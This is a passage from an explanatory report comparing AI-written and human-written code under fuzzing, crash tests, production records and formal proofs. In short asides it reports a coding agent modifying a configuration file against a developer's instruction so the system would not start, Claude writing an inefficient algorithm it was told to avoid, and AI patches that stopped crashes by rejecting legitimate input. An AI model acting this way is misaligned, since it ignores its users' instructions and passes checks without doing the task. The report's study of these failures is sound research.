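AFL++, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer, works differently. A special compiler adds code that records which parts of the program run. AFL++ starts from a few sample inputs, makes small random changes to them and runs the program on the results. If a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, AFL++ keeps it and changes it further.

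Suppose a program checks the first four letters of its input one at a time and crashes only if they are DUMP. A black-box fuzzer that picks each byte at random has a 1 in 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) chance of producing them on each try. A coverage-guided fuzzer such as AFL++ needs about 256 tries to find the D, which takes the program to its second check. The fuzzer keeps that input and works on the next letter. In the ideal case, where it always changes the right byte, it needs about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries in total.

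AFL++ ran two campaigns on each utility, one that varied the data with no options set and one that varied the options with the data fixed. It could therefore miss faults that need a particular option and particular data together, although the black-box tests could find them. It also could not test `less`, which needs a terminal.

Both versions of each utility received the same starting inputs and settings. Several AFL++ campaigns ran for days, but Shafique and colleagues don't state a fixed running time, so it is unclear whether the two versions were tested for the same length of time.

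If a utility passed all 4,280 black-box tests, its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about one in 1,400 by the 3/*n* rule. The rule can't be used for the AFL++ campaigns because AFL++ derives each new input from earlier ones, so the inputs are not independent.

### Failures by utility

| Utility | Purpose | Human version | AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat` | Prints files | None | None |
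| `dash` | Runs typed commands and scripts | 2 crashes | None |
| `dc` | Calculates to any precision | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| `grep` | Searches text for patterns | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| `less` | Displays text by the page | 3 crashes | None |
| `make` | Builds software | 1 crash | None |
| `ptx` | Indexes words with their context | 1 crash, 1 hang | 1 crash, 1 hang |
| `strings` | Finds readable text in binary files | None | None |
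| `tac` | Prints files with the last line first | 1 crash, 1 hang | None |
| `tnftp` | Transfers files | 7 crashes | 1 crash |
| Total | | 15 crashes, 4 hangs | 2 crashes, 3 hangs |

The AI version had fewer failures than the human version on five utilities and the same number on the other five. If both were equally likely to have fewer failures, the same side would come out ahead on all five by chance one time in 16. The totals depend heavily on `tnftp`, but without it the human versions still had 12 failures and the AI versions had 4.

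Nine of the 24 failures came from two existing libraries that both versions of the utilities used. One handles search patterns, in which a plus sign means "one or more of the preceding item". For each plus sign, the library copies everything the sign applies to, so each additional plus sign in a row doubles the work. A pattern with 27 consecutive plus signs can need more than 100 gigabytes of memory. This fault made both versions of `grep` hang. The other library, libedit, lets users edit a command as they type it, and it crashed both versions of `tnftp` when the input contained an unmatched quotation mark. Miller and colleagues had described that fault in their earlier study.

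Without the library failures, the human code has 11 crashes and 2 hangs, and the AI code has no crashes and 2 hangs. Shafique and colleagues write that AI code was more likely to hang, but it hung more only as a share of its failures (3 of 5, compared with 4 of 19 for the human code), not in absolute terms.

These are counts of distinct faults and not failure probabilities, because the study does not report how many inputs triggered each fault.

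More faults probably remain in both sets of programs, because the two fuzzing methods found no crashes in common. Black-box fuzzing found 7 and AFL++ found 10, although three of the 7 were in `less`, which AFL++ could not test. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports a similar result at Google. Over six months, a fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and a bug-finding system based on a language model found 45, with an overlap of only 25%. A separate experiment put the overlap at about 60%, which still leaves many faults that only one method could find.

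The Wisconsin result reverses that of *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (2024), which reported that fuzzing made model-written code crash and hang more often than human-written code, and attributed this to a lack of defensive checks. Both the models and the ways of using them have changed since then, so the two studies can't show how much of the improvement came from Opus 4.8 and how much from the five stages.

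### A crash in tnftp and a hang in ptx

The human version of `tnftp` lets users define macros, which are short lists of commands that can refer to their arguments by number, such as `$1` for the first. The program reads the digits after the dollar sign into a signed 32-bit integer. If a user writes ten 2s, the value 2,222,222,222 is too large for that type and becomes −2,072,745,074 on most machines. The program then checks that the value does not exceed the number of arguments. A negative value passes this check, and the program uses it as a position in the argument list. It tries to read memory far outside the list, and the operating system stops it.

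Several faults in Claude's C Compiler also involved the range of signed integers, so people and models can both make this kind of mistake.

For every word in a text, `ptx` prints a line that shows the word with its surroundings. The AI version hangs because it rescans the surrounding text for each word and builds the line one character at a time, not because of a memory problem. When the text contains line breaks, the surroundings are short and the program is slow but doesn't hang. A 100-megabyte file of this kind took about 10 minutes, compared with 15 seconds for the human version.

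When a file has no line breaks, the program treats the whole file as the surroundings of every word. Doubling the file doubles both the number of words and the work for each word, so the program takes four times as long. A 2.6-megabyte file took more than 10 minutes. At the same rate of growth, a 100-megabyte file would take (100/2.6)² ≈ 1,480 times as long, or about ten days. Claude had written this algorithm despite an explicit instruction to avoid inefficient ones.

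The human-written version also hung, but for a different reason. One of its variables became negative, a case that later code didn't handle, and a loop ran forever.

### Crashes compared with hangs

Human programmers have produced the same pattern of failures as Claude when their language ruled out most memory errors. Miller and colleagues also tested 14 utilities that volunteers had rewritten in Rust, which checks that a program stays within its arrays. Three hung and none crashed. The running time of the Rust version of `ptx` also grew with the square of the file's length, and the researchers estimated that it would need 155 hours to process a single 93-megabyte line. Rust's array checks don't prevent a programmer from choosing a slow algorithm.

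Hangs are harder to identify than crashes because the result depends on how long the tester waits. Miller and colleagues allowed 300 seconds in the earlier study, and the AFL++ limit for `grep` was 10 seconds. Both versions of the calculator `dc` count as hanging because random input made them raise a huge number to a huge power, which they would eventually have finished with enough memory. A flight-control program that must respond ten times a second would fail long before reaching any of these limits. Fuzzing with generous limits can therefore miss timing faults that matter in safety-critical software, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

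Crash counts can also understate the harm from memory errors. In the human version of `less`, two of the three crashes came from reading one place outside a block of memory. Such a read does not always cause a crash, because a program that is allowed to read that location may continue with a wrong value. The absence of detected memory errors in the agent's own code may therefore matter more than the difference in crashes suggests.

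### Clean exits and wrong answers

The oracle in this study detected only crashes and hangs, so no amount of this fuzzing would have caught the eleven useless options in `less`. Regehr's tests of the C compiler also compared outputs.

The AI versions avoided some failures by accepting fewer kinds of input. The human version of `dash` crashed on a contrived input in which the marker that ends a block of text also opened another block. The AI version can't parse such a marker, so it reports a syntax error and exits cleanly. The AI version of `tac` avoided the fault in the pattern library by using a stricter syntax that rejects repeated plus signs.

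In `tnftp`, the AI version avoided a second libedit fault because it never switches on support for the user's character set. It also silently discards any character outside the basic English set, so typing `café.txt` would presumably request `caf.txt`. Shafique and colleagues do not treat this as an error because the manual doesn't specify a character encoding, and the fuzzer recorded a pass.

Researchers at Northwestern University gave coding agents 112 real security bugs to fix, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). A third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash still failed the tests the project's maintainers had written for their own fix. One kind of bad patch for the language PHP stopped the crash by rejecting any unusual input, which also blocked legitimate uses.

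Fuzzing is poor at finding errors in output, even with a model's help. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a trial on 21 known logic bugs, which make software break one of its own rules, often without crashing. Fuzzing guided by Claude Mythos 5 found none of the bugs without being given the broken rule, and only one when researchers supplied it. When the same model reviewed the code, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it.

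The Wisconsin study could have used differential testing, since every AI version had a human-written counterpart. But someone would have had to judge each difference in output, because the researchers required only that a program follow its manual.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark in which agents rebuild a program they can run but not read, does compare outputs. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any of the 200 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. The agents had no human help and at most six hours for each program, so their scores don't show how the Wisconsin utilities would have done, but they do show that matching a program's output is a much harder test than not crashing.

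### Familiar programs

Writing a Linux utility is a familiar task, and random bytes are rare inputs, so the study covers only one of the four combinations of task and input. Shafique and colleagues acknowledge that most projects do not start with such good documentation, but reply that even these manuals were so incomplete and ambiguous that the design had to change repeatedly, as in any software project.

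The public tests also gave the agents an advantage. Shafique and colleagues included them because such tests often capture edge cases and long-standing assumptions that are hard to work out from a manual. The AI versions therefore benefited from years of other people's debugging. A team writing new control software would have no such tests.

The choice of utilities may have made the human code look worse than usual. Black-box fuzzing alone produced failures in five of the ten human versions, compared with 12% of Linux utilities in the earlier study. Shafique and colleagues chose these ten because they had long experience fuzzing such programs and the programs are widely known. If they favoured programs with a history of failures, newly written versions would tend to look better. On the other hand, the maintainers of these programs had decades to fuzz them, while the agents were forbidden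 to fuzz theirs.

The originals may also have been in Claude's training data. Shafique and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such knowledge is difficult to track, but they inspected both sets of code and saw no noticeable similarities. Differences in size support this finding for some utilities, such as `tac`, which has 412 lines in the AI version and 2,140 in the human one. The failures also support it, since a copy would probably have reproduced some of the 13 faults in the human code itself, and only the calculator's attempt to compute an enormous power recurred.

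But a model can learn from a program without copying it. Claude may have read the code, its bug reports and discussions of how to avoid those bugs. As a partial check on this, ProgramBench made agents write in a different language from the original, so that remembered code would be less useful. Yang, Lieret and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse under this rule, while three GPT models did slightly better. The drop is consistent with the Claude models having relied partly on memory, but they may also have been less skilled in the languages they were still allowed to use.

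## Crashes, retries and records from production

The Linux utilities ran alone, on one input at a time, without interruption. In service, an operator or the operating system may kill a program in the middle of a job. A user who sees no reply may send the same request again, or the user's software may resend it when a time limit expires. Two users may change the same record at once, or the program may read data that an older version wrote.

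Ordinary functional tests usually leave out crashes, retries and production records, because they start from a clean state, call a function once and check the result. But the operational profile, the mix of inputs a program receives in service, has to include the stored data the program starts from and any interruptions while it runs.

### A transfer stopped halfway

This invented Python function moves money between two accounts in an SQLite database:

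```
def transfer(conn, source, target, amount):
    conn.execute("UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - ?"
                 " WHERE id = ?", (amount, source))
    conn.execute("UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance + ?"
                 " WHERE id = ?", (amount, target))
    conn.commit()
```

The caller supplies `conn`, the database connection. Suppose Ann has 100 and sends 30 to Ben, who has nothing. The server crashes after the debit but before the credit, and an operator reruns the job. The result depends on a setting that does not appear in the function.

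| | Default mode | Autocommit mode |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Ann 100, Ben 0 | Ann 100, Ben 0 |
| After the crash | Ann 100, Ben 0 | Ann 70, Ben 0 |
| After the re-run | Ann 70, Ben 30 | Ann 40, Ben 30 |

In its default mode, Python's `sqlite3` library automatically opens a transaction before the first change. A transaction is a group of changes that the database saves together or not at all, so the crash discards the debit. In autocommit mode, the database saves each change at once, so the debit survives the crash, the re-run takes another 30 from Ann, and 30 is lost. The function would avoid this loss in both modes if it opened the transaction itself with `BEGIN`.

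A transaction doesn't help if the crash comes just after the commit, before the caller learns that the transfer succeeded. The retry sends a second 30, leaving Ann with 40 and Ben with 60. The total is still 100, so a check for missing money would find nothing wrong. To prevent the second transfer, the caller has to give each request an identifier. The function then records the identifier in the same transaction and skips any request it has already carried out.

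Testing more inputs can't expose either fault unless something also interrupts the program. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one server in autocommit mode makes a million transfers a day, one after another, with a millisecond between debit and credit. Those gaps add up to 1,000 of the day's 86,400 seconds, so a kill at a random moment has about a 1.2% chance of losing a payment. If something kills the process 20 times a day, the server loses a payment about every four days, or one in 4.3 million transfers, but a test of a billion transfers without a kill would find no failures.

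### Crash tests on 9,100 solutions

In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) looked for faults of this kind in AI-written code. They wrote 24 short requests like those a developer might give a coding assistant. Eleven of the tasks use only a database, eight combine a database with an outside effect such as an email, and five use only files. The basic requests don't mention crashes.

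Six of the ten models were small code models that the researchers ran on their own graphics processors. The other four were hosted: Gemma 4 26B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model wrote ten solutions for each wording of each task, without tools or a second attempt.

The test program first ran a solution normally to check that it worked. It then found each call that would change something outside the solution, such as a database command, a file write or an email, and crashed the solution just before that call. It ran the solution again with the same arguments and inspected the data. It did this at up to 40 points in each solution, in both database modes, for a total of 202,401 scenarios.

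The oracle used rules for each task to detect half-finished changes, such as a debit without a credit, and repeated work, such as a second refund. Some solutions built supposedly unique identifiers from the clock, so a re-run looked safe only if it happened within the same second. The researchers therefore simulated the clock and started every re-run ten minutes later. Two people who judged 48 verdicts without seeing the test program's evidence agreed with it on 43. The five disagreements were about how to apply the rules, such as whether a leftover file that no record refers to counts as damage.

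### Safety that came from the library

With the basic request, 2,049 of 2,400 solutions worked. Even in the default mode, 39% of these left the data half-changed after at least one crash. The rate was 8% on database-only tasks, where the library's hidden transaction helps, 68% on file tasks, and 60% on tasks with an outside effect, such as sending an email, which a transaction can't undo. Many solutions to the email tasks didn't supply an identifier, although the requests specified that the email service would ignore a repeat carrying the same one.

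Mahmud and colleagues then tested autocommit mode on the 1,092 working database solutions that had come through every crash in the default mode without half-changed data. In autocommit mode, crashes left the data half-changed in 54% of them, ranging from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The researchers call this code safe by accident. All of it still worked in autocommit mode when nothing interrupted it, so it would have passed a functional test in either mode.

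On the money-transfer task, 39% of working solutions were safe by accident, compared with 74% on the order-refund task. Both tasks need the same protection, but a bank transfer is the standard textbook example of a transaction, so the models may have memorized the pattern for transfers and failed to apply it to refunds.

Django, a popular web framework, uses autocommit mode by default. A function that passed its crash tests in one application could therefore lose its protection when a team moves it unchanged to one that uses autocommit.

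Reviewers could easily miss the fault because Python's `with conn:` block looks like a transaction. The block commits or rolls back an open transaction but doesn't open one, so it gives no protection in autocommit mode. About 12% of the working database code used the block. Of those solutions, 73% were safe by accident, compared with none of the solutions that opened a transaction with `BEGIN`.

Mahmud and colleagues did not test any human-written solutions, and they note that human programmers may rely on the same default. The 54% is not an industry estimate, because their tasks are not a sample of real business software. It is a share of programs, not a failure probability, which would depend on how often something kills the process at a vulnerable point. The tests did not include power cuts or crashes during recovery, and they ran one copy of a solution at a time, so they do not show how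 the programs handle simultaneous users.

### Asking for crash safety

The researchers also gave the models the same tasks with one extra sentence. The table shows how much of the working database code could leave the database half-changed if a crash interrupted it in autocommit mode.

| Extra sentence | Small code models | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 54% |
| The code will run in production | 73% | 43% |
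| The connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |
| Data must stay consistent after a crash, and re-running must be safe | 52% | 27% |

The small models made no significant use of the information about autocommit mode and kept relying on a transaction that, according to the request, they would not get. For the hosted models, the same information worked about as well as a direct request for crash safety. When the researchers gave two of the hosted models a note naming the default mode instead, the unsafe share fell by only 5 or 6 points, so these models were responding to the content of the autocommit note and not merely to the presence of a note.

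The direct request also asked for safe re-runs. With it, the share of the hosted models' working solutions that repeated work fell from 18% to 0.3%. For the small models, the share fell only from 33% to 29%.

For the repair experiment, the researchers took 265 unsafe solutions by the small models and asked all ten models to fix each one. The hosted models fixed 85% to 98% on the first attempt and 95% to 99% after a second attempt. The small models fixed 1% to 52% on the first attempt, and 13% to 34% of their repairs introduced a kind of failure that the original didn't have. Showing a model the exact crash that had caused the failure raised the success rate by only 3.2 percentage points compared with telling it only the requirement and that the code didn't meet it.

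The better models could therefore write crash-safe code but often didn't until asked. As with the stale flag in the avionics example, someone has to think of the event and write it into the requirements. A coding agent that tests its own work might do better than these single attempts, but if it ran its crash tests only in the default mode, the library would mask the same faults.

### A year of C++ at Google

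Production records add to crash tests by showing some of what actually went wrong in service. The largest set for AI-written code comes from Google. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.52 million code changes in the company's shared codebase from April 2025 to April 2026, with a detailed analysis of 10.46 million lines of C++.

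Google's editing tools recorded whether each byte came from an AI feature or a person, and the researchers carried those records through to the submitted version. A line that a model wrote and a developer partly rewrote therefore counts as a mixture. Over the year, the share of C++ changes that were mostly AI-written rose from 28% to 60%. The researchers compared the processor and memory use of about 6,000 AI-heavy functions with that of about 6,000 mostly human-written ones that had been edited a similar amount.

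| Measure | AI-written changes relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
| Sanitizer findings | about 1.3 times |
| Review comments that blocked submission | 1.92 times |
| Time until the change was merged | 1.19 times |
| Reverts | about 0.9 times |

A build failure means the code does not compile or fit together, so it delays work but can't hurt a user. A sanitizer is a set of checks, compiled into a program, that reports memory errors and other undefined behaviour as the program runs. It can find only faults that the inputs trigger. A revert undoes a submitted change.

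Tran and colleagues describe these comparisons as unadjusted. The AI-written changes had a median of 89 lines, compared with 33. A larger change has more chances to break a build, so size may explain some or all of the excess. The difference in size also makes the lower revert rate more impressive.

The static-analysis results do account for code size, because they count warnings per thousand lines. Warnings about correctness and safety were slightly less common in AI-written code, at 0.94 times the human rate. Warnings about memory lifetime and ownership were less common still, at 0.71 times. Warnings about numbers and type conversions, the kind of mistake behind most of the faults in Claude's C Compiler, were more common, at 1.25 times. Over the year, processor use grew about 5% more in AI-heavy functions than in human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more.

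The AI cohort includes both autocompleted code and code written by agents, using several generations of models. The records don't identify the models, so nobody can tell whether the older ones caused most of the problems. Developers may also have given AI tools different kinds of work than they did themselves.

### What a low revert rate leaves out

The revert rate is a useful measure of faults that appear quickly. Tran and colleagues take it as a sign that automated checks and reviewers catch fatal errors before deployment or immediately afterwards. But a revert happens only if someone notices a failure, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. A rare fault may not appear until months later, when other code depends on the change and undoing it is no longer practical.

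A function that runs 1,000 times a day and fails once in a million runs has about a 3% chance of failing in its first 30 days. The invented figures below compare 10,000 changes written by people with 10,000 written by AI, where the AI-written changes contain four times as many faults of this kind.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts for ordinary faults in the first month | 200 | 180 |
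| Changes with a rare fault | 100 | 400 |
| Rare faults that appear in the first month | 3 | 12 |
| Reverts if every visible rare fault leads to one | 203 | 192 |

Google's figures don't suggest that AI-written code contains more rare faults, but they can't rule it out, because the code could contain more of them and still have the lower revert rate. For example, a money transfer that can save a debit without the credit would compile and pass its tests. A sanitizer wouldn't report it either, because saving a debit alone is a valid database operation.

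The revert rate was also measured on code that had been through human review. Reviewers blocked AI-written changes nearly twice as often as human-written ones, and may have caught faults that would otherwise have led to reverts. A company with lighter review could not expect the same rate.

### Amazon's outages and the Moonwell loss

News reports have blamed AI-written code for several failures, but few published accounts establish both who wrote the code and what triggered the failure. The accounts of Amazon's outages in early 2026 do not establish both. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw an internal Amazon document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and a later version that omitted this. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate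 advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon has an obvious interest in giving this account, and its claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with the inaccurate advice. But the phrase in the document could refer to advice as well as code, so it doesn't establish that a model wrote any code that failed. If Amazon's version is right, old data contributed by misleading an engineer, not by making a finished program fail.

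Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, is a better documented case. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces a loss in February 2026 to a code change that lists Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. Moonwell's borrowers put up one currency as security for a loan in another. If the security is worth too little, outsiders may repay part of the loan and take the security at a discount.

One of the accepted currencies, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 units of another, ether. To get its price in dollars, the code should have multiplied that ratio by the dollar price of ether, then about $1,960:

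1.12 × 1,960 ≈ 2,200

The new configuration left out the multiplication and gave a price of $1.12. Outsiders took 1,096 cbETH from borrowers who appeared to have almost no collateral left, and Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million in unpaid loans. Its monitoring detected the discrepancy, but Moonwell's rules required five days of voting and waiting before anyone could correct the price.

The calculation would be wrong at every ether price except exactly $1, so this was not a rare-input failure, and a single test with a realistic price would have exposed it. Protos quotes a developer who said that automated integration tests catch such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and that the project had no test for implausible prices. A check in the running program would also have helped, for example by refusing any price that falls by more than half in one update.

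The co-author line shows that Claude contributed, but not who left out the multiplication. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed Claude later said even senior developers could have made the same mistake. The incident is evidence of inadequate testing, but it can't show that AI-written code is more likely than human-written code to contain such an error.

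### Service logs and incident records

A team can use service logs to find how many requests are repeats and how often processes restart, and add these events to its operational profile. In the formula for failure probability, the logs provide the share *s* of each class of input, and tests such as those by Mahmud and colleagues can provide the failure rate *f* within that class. A team that knows how often its servers lose a process mid-job can judge how much an unprotected transfer matters.

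Logs describe past use, though, and conditions can change quickly. GitHub's availability report for April (GitHub, 2026) describes a client software update that tripled or quadrupled requests to one internal service and helped exhaust a rate limit. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* attributes a much longer failure to a new peak in traffic. Developers were then making 2.9 billion commits a month on the site, up from 1.4 billion in April.

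Retries made the August outage worse. In its August report, GitHub (2026) says a hidden fault in client software slowed the recovery of the service that issues access tokens for its coding assistant, Copilot. When a token request failed, the code editor VS Code could send several more and get stuck in a loop. Techzine reports that traffic to the service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000.

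Failures changed the input distribution, which made further failures more likely. A test that draws each input independently can't reproduce this effect, and the 3/*n* rule doesn't account for it.

Stored data can also change while a program still depends on it. In August 2025, GitHub engineers removed a database column they believed was unused, but the library that generated the site's database queries still referred to it. Errors peaked at about 4% of web and API traffic (GitHub, 2025). GitHub does not say whether people or models wrote the code in any of these cases, so the cases are evidence about service conditions, not about AI-written code.

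A log also contains only what its designers chose to record. If a retry refunds a customer twice, a simple request log shows two successes. Without request identifiers, someone reading the log can't tell a retry from a new order. A crash may also destroy the entries written just before it. Rare events may be missing too. By the 3/*n* rule, an event that never appears among a million logged requests could still occur up to three times per million, or three times a day on the server that handles a million transfers daily.

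Incident records have the opposite gap. They contain failures but no count of successful runs. Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker from researchers at Georgia Tech, works backwards from each security fix to the change that introduced the vulnerability, then checks that change for the signature of an AI tool. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that by March 2026 the researchers had analysed 43,849 advisories and linked 74 vulnerabilities to AI-written code.

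That is about 0.17%, but one of the researchers, Hanqing Zhao, warns that 74 is a lower bound and not a ratio, because developers often remove the signatures. The agent program OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases. Security faults also differ from the accidents in this section because attackers search for inputs that trigger failures, so an input's rarity in normal use gives little protection.

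Other records concern the agents themselves rather than the programs they write. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 problem reports about coding models and confirmed 547 safety failures. In one, an agent changed a configuration file after a developer had told it not to modify existing code, and the system would not start. Many of the reports leave out the user's exact request, so readers often can't tell how unfamiliar the task was.

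To estimate the probability that AI-written code will fail in production, a company would need to know whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty lines, what input or event triggered each failure and how many times the code had run without failing. Google's records show authorship in unusual detail, and the IBM fault data that Adams analysed included machine usage, but none of the production records described here contains all three kinds of information.

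## AI-written code with a formal proof, and what the proof leaves out

A formal proof is a chain of logical steps showing that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, including inputs that never came up in testing or production. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into three parts: the implementation, which runs; the specification, which defines correct behaviour for all valid inputs; and the proof, which connects them.

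The heading function from the introduction shows how a few steps can cover every input. Its precondition, the condition that inputs must meet, is that both headings are at least 0 and less than 360. Its postcondition, the condition that the result must meet, is that the turn is no more than 180 degrees. The difference *d* between the headings then lies between −360 and 360, which leaves three cases:

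- If *d* is above 180, the function subtracts 360. The result lies between −180 and 0, so its size is below 180.
- If *d* is from −180 to 180, the function changes nothing, and the size is at most 180.
- If *d* is below −180, the function again changes nothing, and the size is above 180.

The proof fails in the last case, which contains exactly the inputs on which the function fails. Adding 360 to *d* in that case repairs the function and completes the proof. The same three steps cover all 129,600 pairs of whole-number headings and every fraction of a degree, but they don't cover inputs that break the precondition. If another program supplies a wanted heading of 720 and a present heading of 0, the repaired function returns 360 instead of 0.

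Most recent work on AI-written code checks such proofs with Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language, and Verus is a tool for Rust. In both, the author adds hints to the code and an automatic solver tries to work out the rest of the proof. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which the author builds a proof step by step, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

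### A sorting function that returns nothing

A proof is only as good as its specification. Suppose the specification of a sorting function demands that the output be in ascending order, meaning that no item is smaller than the one before it. This function meets it:

```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

If a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no items to be out of order. The proof takes one step and holds for every input. Obvious fixes to the specification leave other gaps.

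| What the output must satisfy | Wrong program that still passes | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| Ascending order and the same length as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ascending order and no values added or lost | Return each value once | 1, 3 |
| Ascending order and each value as often as in the input | None | |

Almost any ordinary test would expose these three programs, so it is worth running a few tests alongside a proof. They can reveal that the specification is wrong.

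Specifications can also be too strict. An author may mean "if the list is not empty, the first output is its smallest item" but write "the list is not empty and the first output is its smallest item". No program can satisfy the second version when the list is empty, so a correct program fails verification.

### Half of a benchmark's specifications

Both kinds of mistake are common even in specifications that experts wrote for a benchmark. The CLEVER benchmark contains 161 short tasks adapted from HumanEval, each with a human-written specification in Lean. Given an English description of the task, a model must write its own specification and prove it equivalent to the human one. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the human specification. In the original 2025 evaluation, the best systems completed all these steps for one task.

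In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the tasks to agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best total rose to 59, but the agents also argued that 80 of the 161 human specifications were wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed each of these findings and accepted them all. In 15 cases, the specification used "and" in place of "if", the error described above. Another 13 descriptions had more than one reasonable reading, like the angle rule in the missile specification, and the benchmark accepted only one.

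A completed proof often didn't reveal these errors. Claude's agent completed proofs for 34 tasks in which the specification or a supporting definition was flawed, and GPT-5.4's agent did so for 33. Some of those programs may still match the English description, but the proofs don't show which ones, because both correct and incorrect programs can satisfy a weak specification.

On the 78 tasks with sound specifications and no other defects, GPT-5.4 wrote and proved a program for 72, or 92%. When Claude wrote its own specifications, it succeeded on 151 of 157 feasible tasks, or 96%. That figure deserves more caution, since the same model wrote the specification, the program and the proof, and also judged whether its specification matched the description. Sosso and colleagues checked those judgements by hand. (Two of the four infeasible tasks depend on unsolved problems in mathematics.)

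### Current scores in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Most benchmarks give the model the specification. Of the eight compared in *P³* (2026), only CLEVER and VERINA require the model to write one. VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, mostly uses tests to check the model's specification, because its automatic prover rarely determines whether the specification is right.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection, with 12,504 specifications. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for generating code and its proof from a formal specification. People wrote some of the specifications, and language models translated others between the three languages or derived them from English documentation. Each model had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. A solution counted if the checker accepted it and a second program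 found no attempt to bypass the proof.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

No single model achieved the study's headline figures, which are in the last column. The tasks also differ somewhat between languages, but the gap remains when only VERINA's problems are counted. With the specification supplied, the best model solved 76.4% of them in Dafny and 15.3% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean scores were low because models had trained mainly on mathematical proofs rather than proofs about programs, which would make proving programs correct in Lean an unfamiliar task.

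These scores are already out of date. GPT-5 solved 3.7% of the CLEVER tasks in that study, while GPT-5.4 wrote and proved programs for 65% of them in the audit by Sosso and colleagues. GPT-5.4 worked as an agent with Lean's search tools and much more time, so the model itself may account for only part of the gain.

A high score can also include proofs that code meets a flawed specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) therefore reused only 423 of the Lean tasks, leaving out sets whose specifications came from English documentation, from informal Python, or partly from code scraped from GitHub.

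VeriContest, published in May 2026, has 946 contest problems in Rust with specifications that experts reviewed. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that in an evaluation by VeriContest's creators, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the English description for 92.18% of the problems. It did much worse at proving code correct in Verus, producing an accepted proof for only 13.95% of the problems when given a correct program and its specification.

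### A compression library written and proved by Claude

The benchmark programs are mostly single functions, but lean-zip is a whole library, a Lean version of zlib, the C library that many systems use to compress data. Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude write it in early 2026. De Moura (2026) describes the process in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* but does not name the version of Claude. He is Lean's chief architect, so he has an interest in its success.

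The agents first wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean and ran zlib's existing tests on it. They then stated and proved its main properties, and began a faster version that they would have to prove equivalent to the readable one. Pant (2026) reports in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that the work took about a week and the proof is 32,000 lines long.

The main theorem is that, for any data shorter than 1,073,741,824 bytes (1 GiB) and any compression level,

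decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit is a precondition of the proof, and it comes from how Claude built the proof, not from zlib. But a slide in de Moura's March talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), describes the proof as covering every possible input. By June, slides from Lean (2026) included a more general theorem that lets the caller set the maximum output size, though the data must still fit within it.

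Even without a size limit, this theorem would be a weak specification by itself. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, but a decompressor in real use receives files from other programs, some damaged or malicious. Claude proved further properties of the compression format and its checksum, and the zlib tests are some evidence that the results are compatible.

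The task was also partly familiar. The compression format has a public standard, and Senjak (2018) had already written a compressor and decompressor for it in Coq, another proof assistant, and proved that the decompressor reverses the compressor. Claude may have learned from that work.

### What 105 million fuzzing runs found

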